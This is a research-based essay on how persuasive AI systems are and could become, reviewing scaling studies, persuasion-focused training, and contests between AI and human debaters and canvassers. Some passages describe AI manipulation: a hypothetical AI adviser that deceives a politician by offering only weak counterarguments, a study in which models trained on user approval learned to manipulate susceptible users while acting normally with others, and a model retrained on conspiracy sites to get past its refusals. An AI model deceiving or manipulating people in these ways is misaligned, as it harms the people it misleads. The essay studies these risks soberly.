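Charismatic leaders can go further and get followers to devote their lives to a cause. Humans have done this, so it must be possible for some persuader in some circumstances. But the circumstances may matter more than the persuader's skill. Rasputin gained influence at the Russian court largely because the Tsar and Tsarina believed he could help their son, who had haemophilia. Jim Jones led more than 900 people to their deaths at Jonestown in 1978, but he had first isolated them in the jungle of Guyana, armed guards stood by,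 and about 300 of the dead were children.

An AI might surpass any human leader by talking to millions of people separately and tailoring its message to each. If it could persuade one person as well as a charismatic leader can, it would need little more than access to the others. But advertisers and religions already adapt their messages to different groups, and personalisation has added very little in experiments, so finer tailoring may not help much.

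This fourth level of the scale also includes a second kind of persuader, which can make people act out of character by means they don't understand. Supporters of the idea point out that people sometimes do things they can't explain afterwards, and that a system with enough data might learn what triggers this. Hypnosis is the nearest human example, but it seems to depend on a willing subject. Success with willing people may be a poor guide to how well a persuader would do with unwilling ones.

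The top level is complete control, where the right noise would make a person lift an arm or pick up an axe. The narrow-channel argument is most convincing here. Every action has a brain state that produces it, but words and sounds may be unable to produce that state. Even if they could, an AI would need to know far more about the person's brain than a conversation reveals.

The scale combines several kinds of ability. Its lower levels are based on how a persuader compares with humans, and its upper levels on how many people it reaches and what they will do. A chatbot could get ten million people to choose a different book but be unable to get any of them to join a cult, and placing it at a single level would hide that difference.

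### Adding up every persuader's skills

People who expect AI to reach the higher levels often argue that different people fall for different persuaders, such as preachers, salesmen or politicians, and that perhaps almost everyone is susceptible to somebody. A system with all of these persuaders' skills could then persuade most people, even though no single human can.

How many people a system could win over by combining different persuaders' skills depends on how much the persuaders' audiences overlap. Suppose each of 20 persuaders can win over 10% of people. If people who are susceptible to one are no more or less likely to be susceptible to the others, about 12% of people (0.9 to the 20th power) would resist all 20, and a system with all their skills could win over the other 88%. But if all 20 succeed with the same people, the combined system would still win over only 10%.

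Nobody has measured this overlap for extreme acts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested something similar on a small scale when they let an AI choose among all their strategies for getting signatures. This raised signing by 23.7 points, compared with 21.2 for the best single strategy. With about 1,000 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Combining the strategies added little, perhaps because they worked on many of the same people or because the AI was bad at judging which one suited whom.

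The argument also depends on persuaders succeeding through skills that a machine could copy. Milgram's variations suggest that much of their success can come from their position instead. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, full obedience fell by about two-thirds. When he left and an apparently ordinary volunteer proposed the shocks, only about a fifth of people gave the maximum shock. Learning to speak exactly like the experimenter would not give an AI his laboratory, his standing as a scientist or his presence in the room, just as no skill could give it a mother's relationship with her child.

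So the combined-skills argument fails if it claims that an unfamiliar AI in a chat window would have the combined influence of every preacher, parent and president. But an AI could still earn a strong position of its own. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser has been right many times, including once when ignoring it cost the state $40 million. The AI then claims that a long-serving human adviser is secretly working against the politician. Staff who use the same AI repeat its suspicions, and reports written with its help support them. When the politician asks for arguments against the claim, the AI gives the weakest ones.

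This route doesn't require the AI to overcome anyone's deepest objections. Dismissing a disloyal adviser is reasonable, and the politician would be wrong only about the facts. The essay accepts that even a very powerful AI wouldn't convince people that 1 + 1 = 3. Its scenario requires that the AI has earned trust by being useful, that it influences most of the politician's other sources, and that no independent person or rival AI exposes the lie. The essay argues that rival AIs might cooperate or never be in a position to check each other. That is plausible in some systems, but an institution can deliberately keep its sources separate.

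An AI that could offer people something or threaten them would have another way to make up for its lack of presence. *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a forum post, concludes that the most effective method is to bribe or blackmail someone and convince them that you will follow through. Money and threats can get people to do things that argument alone would not, so a successful bribe or threat shows little about what people can be talked into.

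### Inputs that bypass reasoning

Someone can make an image-recognition program classify a vase as a cat by altering the picture with carefully calculated, barely visible changes. If human brains had similar weaknesses, an AI might influence people without giving them a reason or even a false belief.

Veerabadran and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They altered photographs to push an image-recognition program towards a particular answer. They then showed people pairs of altered photographs and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, even when neither showed one. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. The effect appeared even when no pixel changed by more than 2 out of 256 brightness levels and people could look for as long as they liked.

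This is evidence that an input designed to fool a machine can also influence people without their noticing. But participants had to choose between two pictures with no good reason to prefer either, so a very small influence could decide their answer. The altered images didn't make them mistake a vase for a cat. Most important decisions involve stronger reasons, which such a small influence would rarely outweigh, and nobody has shown that altered images can make someone carry out an action the manipulator chose.

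Flashing lights can cause seizures in some people. In December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* that contained them sent nearly 700 people in Japan to hospital, many with seizures. The lights bypassed reasoning, but most viewers had no such reaction, and a seizure is a breakdown of coordinated behaviour. No known image or sound can bypass reasoning and make someone walk across a room and open a particular door, which would take a long sequence of precise movements that adjusted to whatever was in the way.

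## How persuasiveness changes with model size and training

No AI has shown the kind of control at the top of that scale, but companies may be able to build more persuasive models than today's. A developer can make a model larger, train it specifically to persuade, or give it better instructions. AI persuasion would plateau if all three stopped helping, but if only size did, AI could still improve through training and instructions.

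### Larger models and single messages

The claim that AI persuasion is levelling off rests mainly on one study, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) first released as *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*. They had 24 language models write about ten American political issues, such as border restrictions and assisted suicide. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words per issue, which made 720 messages across all the models. They then measured the opinions of 25,982 Americans, most of whom had just read one of these messages. A control group had read nothing.

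The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret, so the team assumed each had 300 billion. The team trained the other 22 models, all openly available, to follow instructions using the same 10,000 examples, so that differences in this training wouldn't distort the comparison.

The team fitted a curve to the results:

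effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(size ÷ typical size).

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount whenever the number inside it is multiplied by the same factor. Doubling a model's size therefore adds 0.87 points (1.26 × 0.69), whatever its starting size. A tenfold increase adds 2.9 points (1.26 × 2.30).

| Increase in size | Parameters added | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
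| 1 billion to 10 billion | 9 billion | 2.9 |
| 10 billion to 100 billion | 90 billion | 2.9 |
| 100 billion to 1 trillion | 900 billion | 2.9 |

Each extra point therefore takes many more parameters than the one before. But a logarithm has no maximum, so the curve keeps rising as long as developers keep multiplying the size of their models.

The signs of flattening come from comparing individual models. Some with only 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, although, based on the curve, a model with 300 billion parameters should beat one with 7 billion by 4.7 points. The curve may bend at the top, or the estimates for single models may be too imprecise to show the difference. The team found no evidence that a bending curve fitted better, but with only two models at the top, both of unknown size, their check could easily have missed a bend.

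Model size also helped much more on some issues, such as privatising veterans' healthcare, than on others, such as affirmative action. If the variation between issues follows a bell curve, a tenfold increase in size would change persuasiveness by about −1 to +7 points on 95% of issues.

### What the larger models did better

To find out why larger models were more persuasive, the team scored each message for "task completion", giving one mark each for readable English, staying on topic, and arguing for the side it was assigned. Models that averaged two marks or fewer had no persuasive effect, and persuasiveness rose steeply as the average approached three. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language didn't reliably predict how persuasive a model was.

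When the team adjusted for task completion, in effect comparing models of different sizes that scored the same, the effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. To see how this could happen, suppose any competent message moves readers by 9 points and nonsense moves them by none. A small model that writes competently two-thirds of the time has an average effect of 6 points, and a larger one that always does so has an effect of 9. A model ten times larger than that would still have an effect of 9, because there are no failures left to eliminate.

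GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had the maximum score. This is the best evidence for a plateau in the literature because it shows that one source of improvement has run out. The 2024 version of the paper concluded that a ceiling on the returns to size might be imminent. The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), concluded more cautiously that further increases in size may not add much.

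The caution is justified because the team hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and because larger models nearly always had higher marks, which makes it hard to separate the two effects with only 24 models. The marks also only distinguish nonsense from competent messages. A competent message already gets the maximum of three, so a future model with much better arguments would score no higher.

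The larger models also had few chances to use their abilities in the study. They couldn't answer objections or ask what the reader cared about, and nobody had trained them to persuade. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus are now several generations old.

### Size in conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion*, whose personalisation results appeared earlier, removed several of these restrictions. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models talk with people in Britain about 707 political issues. The experiments included 42,357 different people. The usual figure of 76,977 participants counts some of them more than once.

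Conversation itself made a large difference. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. A plateau in how persuasive short messages can be would therefore not limit how persuasive AI can be in other formats.

This time the team measured a model's size by the computation used to train it, which depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. The gains below are therefore not directly comparable with the 2.9 points in the earlier study.

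| Models compared | Gain from ten times the computation | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All models | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical later training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own later training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The open models give the cleanest comparison, and among them larger models were clearly more persuasive. The effect of size is uncertain for the most advanced models, shown in the bottom row. The interval runs from a loss to a gain as large as the one for the open models, so the result doesn't establish a plateau. Their developers also trained them differently after the initial stage, which could hide any effect of size.

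OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how much this later training can matter. The August 2024 version moved people by 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version by 11.8. The newer version beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which moved people by 10.5 and 9.1 points and are thought to be much larger. In a direct comparison using more of the data, it beat the older version by 3.5 points. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computation, a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to gain 3.5 points from size.

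The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, notes that OpenAI released the two versions only seven months apart. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, or whether it was trying to make the model more persuasive. But a gain of 3.5 points in seven months, with no apparent increase in size, is hard to reconcile with a general plateau at that time.

### How to train a model to persuade

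Post-training is any further training that a model receives after it has learned from general text. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds aimed at persuasion. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples, in this case about 9,000 conversations that had moved people further than their starting views and backgrounds predicted. Reward modelling uses a second model to predict which replies will be most persuasive. It works as follows:

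1. The researchers collect conversations between people and AI, along with each person's opinion before and after. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283.
2. They cut each conversation short at several points, producing one example that ends after the first exchange, another that ends after the second, and so on.
3. They train the reward model to predict from each example how persuasive the whole conversation turned out to be. It also learns to predict the person's next reply and their ratings of the conversation, which discourages it from memorising accidental features of the data.
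4. When someone new sends a message, the persuading model drafts several replies (12 or 20 in these experiments).
5. The reward model scores every draft, and the person sees only the one with the highest score.
6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the conversation ends.

Suppose someone opposes a new tram line because the builders will dig up their street. The first draft reply explains how long the work will take, the second contains a story about a commuter, and the third contains a question about the person's journey to work. If the reward model predicts that the person's final support for the line will be 48 out of 100 with the first draft, 45 with the second and 43 with the third, the person sees the first.

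This process leaves the persuading model unchanged. The gain comes from discarding its weaker drafts, so it depends on how much the drafts differ and how accurately the reward model ranks them. As with the choice between ready-made messages, the gain grows slowly as options are added. Going from 12 drafts to 1,000 would only about double it, even with a perfect reward model.

Reward modelling raised the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by an average of 2.3 points, from a starting level of 7.3. Supervised fine-tuning added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. For models that companies had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5, reward modelling added just 0.63 points to a starting effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent drafts, so the reward model has less to choose between. The researchers also had the reward model choose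 only among drafts that followed the same persuasive strategy, and think that choosing across strategies might work better.

Targeted post-training made AI up to 51% more persuasive, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). This often-quoted figure is a maximum, and the average gain for the most advanced models was only about 6%. The smallest model trained this way, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, became about 50% more persuasive. In an earlier version of the study's paper, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that reward modelling raised this model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

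This kind of training therefore did more to help a weak model catch up than to improve the strongest ones. That could let more people use persuasive AI, since a model this small can run on a laptop and its owner can remove its safeguards. Stronger models may still gain from post-training, because the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o was larger than any gain from reward modelling.

By contrast, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, a smaller experiment, found that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on persuasive arguments increased its effect on readers by 0.30 standard deviations. A random reader of texts the model wrote after fine-tuning would move further than a random reader of texts it wrote just before it about 58% of the time. In the experiment, 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, including some the model wrote at three stages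 of training. Before the fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on conspiracy websites because it otherwise refused to help with persuasion.

The final stage was preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of arguments to favour the one that moved people more. It added only 0.03 standard deviations. With about 170 people in each group, the true gain could plausibly have been as large as 0.2, so this result is weak evidence of a plateau. GPT-4's texts also did no better than a neutral text, which conflicts with much larger experiments and suggests that this one was poor at detecting persuasion.

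The two studies reached different conclusions about whether fine-tuning works, and they used different examples, formats and participants. Neither tested many rounds of training. They show that some kinds of post-training can make a model more persuasive, but not how persuasive a company could make one by combining and repeating these methods.

### Instructions, facts and accuracy

Changing only a model's instructions also had a large effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven more specific strategies. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic instruction's 8.3. Appealing to the listener's moral values and asking at length about their views before arguing both did worse than the basic instruction.

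The most persuasive strategies led models to make more claims that a fact-checker could test. Across strategies, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all combinations of model, training and instructions. Results were similar for how much people said they had learned.

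The claims also tended to become less accurate as models became more persuasive. An automated fact-checker, which agreed closely with two professionals on a sample of messages, rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and accuracy.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding a reward model to Llama | +2.3 | −2.2 |
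| Fine-tuning Llama on successful conversations | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Using the newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the largest Llama to invent information | −0.7 | −2.5 |

The changes in persuasion from fine-tuning and from inventing information could both be due to chance. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

False claims may be a by-product of making many claims quickly, since a model may run out of relevant facts it knows well. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for this. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, having more false ones wasn't associated with more persuasion. However, the instruction to invent information is a weak test of whether lying works, because it increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

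The "maximal-persuasion" estimate described earlier, 15.9 points compared with an average of 9.4, is for a persuader who combines the best model, training, instructions and personalisation. To avoid selecting conversations that went well by chance, the team trained the statistical model behind the estimate on one part of the data and used it to choose conversations from the rest. The chosen conversations averaged 22.5 checkable claims, compared with 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

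At 0.3 points each, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points. If the claims cause the persuasion, adding more must eventually stop working, because people can read only so much in one sitting. The study doesn't show where that happens. Past that point, a model could still improve by choosing better claims.

### What could limit repeated training

A company that wanted the most persuasive AI possible would train it, test it on people, and use the results to train it again. AI has improved quickly at mathematics and programming partly because a computer can check an answer almost instantly, so a model can train on millions of attempts. Persuasion is harder to train because each attempt needs a person, takes several minutes, and may change that person's mind, which makes them less useful for the next attempt.

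The cost alone probably wouldn't stop a large company. Conversations in the study averaged nine minutes, so the 56,283 used for the reward model would take about 8,400 hours. Paying people £10 an hour would cost about £84,000. Chatbot companies also have enormous numbers of real conversations, including some in which a person starts out unsure about a political issue and ends up saying the chatbot convinced them.

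A bigger problem is that people's opinions change for many reasons, so a single conversation provides almost no evidence about which reply caused a shift. With the 20-point spread from the town-centre example, a company would need about 6,300 conversations with each of two versions of a model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference between them. It would need four times as many to detect a half-point difference. As the remaining improvements get smaller, finding each one takes many more conversations.

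Reward models ease this problem by learning from all the conversations at once, but they make mistakes. A system that picks the draft with the highest predicted effect tends to pick drafts the reward model has overrated. The harder a developer optimises against a fixed reward model, the more of the apparent improvement comes from these errors, and only new conversations with people can correct them.

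Practising on simulated people would be much cheaper, but simulations by Moore and colleagues suggested that the tactics learned might fail on humans. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested how well six language models held to their stated beliefs under persuasion and found that resistance didn't rise steadily with model size, so a persuader trained against one of them might learn weaknesses particular to that model. None of the six was among the most advanced models of the time, and more capable ones might imitate people better.

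Developers also have to decide what to reward in training. Opinions measured straight after a conversation are easy to collect, but training on them doesn't reward lasting changes more than ones that fade within days. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, only about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If developers instead measured opinions a month later and waited for the results before starting the next round of training, they could complete at most 12 rounds a year. Some participants would also drop out before answering.

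Companies can already train models on users' approval, which is easier to collect, for example with a thumbs-up button. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small language models to win approval from simulated users. The models learned manipulative tactics, such as encouraging a user's harmful habits. When only a few of the users would reward these tactics, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else.

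That study shows that training can produce manipulation nobody asked for, but its users were other language models, so it doesn't show how often real people would respond the same way. A model trained this way might appear to have stopped improving on average while getting better at manipulating a small minority.

These obstacles make persuasion slower to optimise than mathematics, but none of them limits how persuasive AI can eventually become. A model might also become more persuasive without being trained to persuade, if general improvements help it find better evidence or understand what someone is worried about. *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, for example, found that larger models were more persuasive even though nobody had trained them to persuade.

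### Newer models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether newer models are more persuasive. It reports two experiments with 19,145 people. The first, in August 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The second, in November, used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 again. The models argued about raising the American minimum wage and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents.

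In the first experiment, conversations with AI raised support for the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, AI shifted 13.6% of people to its side, compared with an estimated 5.9% for a video from an earlier study. These figures are shares of people who came to support a position, so they aren't comparable with average shifts on a 100-point scale.

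That earlier study used Claude 3.5 in a similar setting and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues conclude that improvements in AI have made it substantially more persuasive. That may be right, but one study can find a significant difference and another can fail to, even when the underlying effects are similar. The chatbots could also answer people's objections, while the videos could not and lasted less than a minute, so outperforming the videos doesn't show that a model is better with words than the people who made them.

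Comparing the two new experiments directly would be misleading. Grok 4's effect on views of the minimum wage fell from 12.7 percentage points in the first to 10.7 in the second, although it was nominally the same model. This is probably because the design changed. In the second experiment, the AI always argued against the person's starting view, and it argued for the wage increase as well as against it. It is somewhat fairer to compare each model's lead over Grok 4 in the same experiment.

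| Company | Lead over Grok 4, older model | Lead over Grok 4, newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Google | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | −1.0 | 3.8 |

All three leads grew, which is weak evidence that newer models are more persuasive. Chance could explain each increase, and an unusually low result for Grok 4 in the second experiment would have raised all three leads at once. The figures show no sign of a plateau.

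The experiments also show that a test can easily underestimate a new model. Chen and colleagues reused the instruction that had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, which was to provide facts and evidence. It seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive, but GPT-5 shifted 11.0% of people with that instruction and 20.4% with a plain instruction to persuade. A researcher who had tested GPT-5 only with the reused instruction would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI's models had become less persuasive.

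When given the plain instruction, GPT-5 was unusually likely to suggest concrete actions, such as signing a petition or calling a politician. Conversations with more of these suggestions changed opinions more, while those with more sources and statistics did not. The suggestions may not have caused the change, since a model may propose action once someone has started to agree. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that adding facts will always be the best way for AI to persuade.

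Reviews of older studies can't show whether models have become more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found that AI tended to be somewhat less persuasive than humans in the earliest studies, and that the average result moved towards equality as more studies came out. But later studies were also more likely to use live conversations and personalised messages, so better models may not explain the trend.

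To demonstrate a plateau, researchers would need to test successive generations of models on similar people and issues, in the same format, and with the best training and instructions they could find for each model. None of these studies does this. The single-message study comes closest, but it supports a plateau only for short political messages from models not trained to persuade. The conversation experiments show that making a model larger is an expensive way to make it more persuasive, and that changing its training and instructions can increase its persuasiveness more without making it larger.

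## Why AI out-persuades human experts

Most of the tests of successive models compared AI with a control group or with other AI. Contests between AI and human persuaders can also show what gives AI its advantage. If AI wins by finding better arguments, its lead may keep growing as models become more capable, but if it wins by writing faster, its lead will stop growing once it writes as fast as people can read.

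### The evidence up to 2025

As of 2025, the research as a whole showed no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. AI was more persuasive by an average of 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), or 0.4 points if people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

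An average near zero can hide wins and losses that cancel out. About three-quarters of the variation between the 12 results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Most of the comparisons used a single written message, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and none used a model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the reviewers analysed model, format and topic together, AI did better against humans in conversations than in single messages. But they warn that 12 results are too few for an analysis with this many factors, and the same analysis implausibly ranked the GPT-3 models above GPT-4.

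*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared single messages by GPT-4 with ones by human persuasion experts on divisive American issues, in an experiment with 4,955 people. GPT-4's messages were already about as persuasive as the experts', and more persuasive on some issues.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven studies in the review, found a clear lead for AI. The study gave Americans a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and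 the most persuasive humans won £10, twice the basic fee.

People chose the answer their persuader was assigned to argue for 59.9% of the time with a human persuader and 67.5% of the time with Claude. Someone who ignored the persuader would choose that answer half the time, so Claude's effect beyond chance was 17.5 percentage points and the humans' was 9.9. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right, compared with 62% when a human argued for the wrong answers and 55% when Claude did.

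Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each later one. The decline was mostly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, which suggests that people were learning to distrust it. Another model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over the same human persuaders, though it was better than they were at arguing for wrong answers. Those persuaders were ordinary online workers who wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70.

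### The contest with experts

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much harder test. Their four experiments, which produced several of the results in earlier sections, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the three experiments on opinions, every model was instructed to persuade by providing information, and each conversation was about one of ten British policies. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

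The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to debating champions. The "selected laypeople" were the best of 1,154 people who competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

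| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
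| Coached debaters | 43 | £30 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads come from an analysis of all three opinion experiments together, but the lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone. Calculated the same way, AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points.

The human persuaders had strong financial incentives. The best four in each skilled group won between £250 and £1,000. The debaters and selected laypeople also earned about £8 per conversation on average, with higher pay for those who came closer to matching AI's effect. The debaters also chose the issues, by voting for the positions they expected to argue best. AI was still more persuasive on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points, and in nearly every subgroup of listeners.

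The canvassers had the most experience and the highest pay, yet they did no better than the winners of an amateur tournament. They usually raise money in person, so their skills may not transfer well to typing about policy.

Board game players have improved by studying the AI that beats them, and Hackenburg's team gave 43 of the debaters a similar chance. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards, they wrote 19% longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by an estimated 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be due to chance.

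Choosing a different style didn't help the humans either. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

### Whether any individual matched AI

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's average of 13.9 points. The highest was 9.9 points, for one of the coached debaters.

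Estimates of one debater's persuasiveness are much less reliable than group averages. Each debater had about 18 conversations before coaching. With the 20-point spread from the town-centre example, the margin of error for one debater would be about 9 points in either direction, so some mediocre debaters would look excellent by chance. The researchers used a method that moves each person's estimate towards their group's average. This makes the estimates more accurate overall, but it could hide an exceptional debater.

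The researchers also ran the analysis without that adjustment. Three of the 318 estimates (each coached debater has two) were far enough above the estimate for AI to pass a standard statistical test. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as AI, about 16 would have passed by chance.

People in the same group also seem to differ little in underlying ability, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. AI's lead of 6.0 points over the debaters is more than eight times that. If ability follows a bell curve, almost nobody drawn from these groups would match AI. But a bell curve can be a poor guide to exceptional people, and the study didn't include successful politicians, negotiators or salespeople. AI has therefore been shown to out-persuade only the kinds of experts tested, and only at changing a stranger's opinion on a policy in a single text conversation.

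### Raising money

In the fourth experiment, the humans did a task they knew well. Claude Opus 4.6 and eighteen canvassers from the firm AppcoUK each tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Claude's instructions were to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p, a difference of 14.7p (95% confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p). Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5p to 11.6p. With Claude, the share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher, and those who gave donated an average of 12.9p more.

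Listeners also rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven ways the researchers thought a persuader might encourage giving, such as stirring emotion or helping people plan to donate. These ratings don't show that Claude used all seven well, because people who have just been convinced may rate everything about the conversation more highly.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that the study overstates this result, because donations of a fraction of a pound may reveal little about real ones. The firm's real donors had given about £36 on average. Giving away 21p of a bonus is an easier decision, and the canvassers' methods may work better when the request is large enough to make people hesitate. But the experiment does show that AI's advantage extends beyond questionnaire answers.

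### Slowing AI down

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test whether AI's lead depended on this difference in speed and length, the researchers had it wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about 55 words in some conversations of the second experiment.

Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day to correct for earlier errors. For example, if the goal was an average of 51 words and the first half of the sample had averaged 61, the target for the second half would be 41. The restricted AI therefore matched the debaters' message length on average, but not in every message.

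The restricted AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5). The researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions, so the restriction probably caused the drop. Conversations with both versions lasted about six and a half exchanges, so the restriction didn't work by driving people away.

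So at a human pace, AI argued only about as well as a coached champion. This may also help explain why the earlier studies found so little difference. When the task is to write a single message of fixed length, a human can take all the time they need, so AI gains no advantage from writing 300 words in a second.

People's ratings of their conversations suggest why throughput matters. When the researchers slowed AI down, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people learned each fell by about 11.8 points out of 100. Ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well people felt understood fell by about half as much. People rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human, but it was less persuasive.

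The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. The researchers then compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect across 13 groups of conversations, each with a different kind of human persuader or version of AI. The number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, could account for 89% of the variation between the groups' average effects (R² = 0.89). Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75%. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI no longer had a significant lead over humans.

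In the 2026 contest, AI won even though it used fewer words of total certainty, such as "completely", than the humans did. That doesn't fit an earlier explanation for AI's success. Schoenegger and colleagues had found that Claude used more of these words than human persuaders, and that people agreed more often when a persuader used them.

### Why claims may not be the cause

The experiment shows that throughput matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. The restriction made AI's messages shorter and slower as well as less informative. Perhaps long messages impress people whatever they contain, or people lose interest when they have to wait. To separate these effects, researchers would have to vary the number of claims while keeping length and speed the same.

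The R² of 0.89 doesn't show whether the number of claims or the length of the messages made the difference. The 13 groups differed in many ways besides claims, and the groups with the most claims were also AI systems that wrote long messages very quickly. Averaging also smooths out differences between conversations, so a relationship between groups usually looks much tighter than one between individuals. There is some evidence that claims matter more than length, because claims had the stronger association with persuasion when both were analysed together. But this is a correlation, and a persuader who makes more claims may also know the subject better.

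The coached debaters' results are evidence against the idea that the number of claims alone explains persuasion. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, so the debaters must have made between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 and had the same effect. Either the debaters' claims were better, or something else about talking to them made up the difference.

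Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why making more claims might work. Each claim might add a little persuasion. More claims might raise the chance of including the one that convinces a particular listener. Or people might treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. If the second explanation is right, a model that could predict which argument would convince someone could make that argument and skip the other 36. If the third is right, people could protect themselves by learning to ignore the number of arguments.

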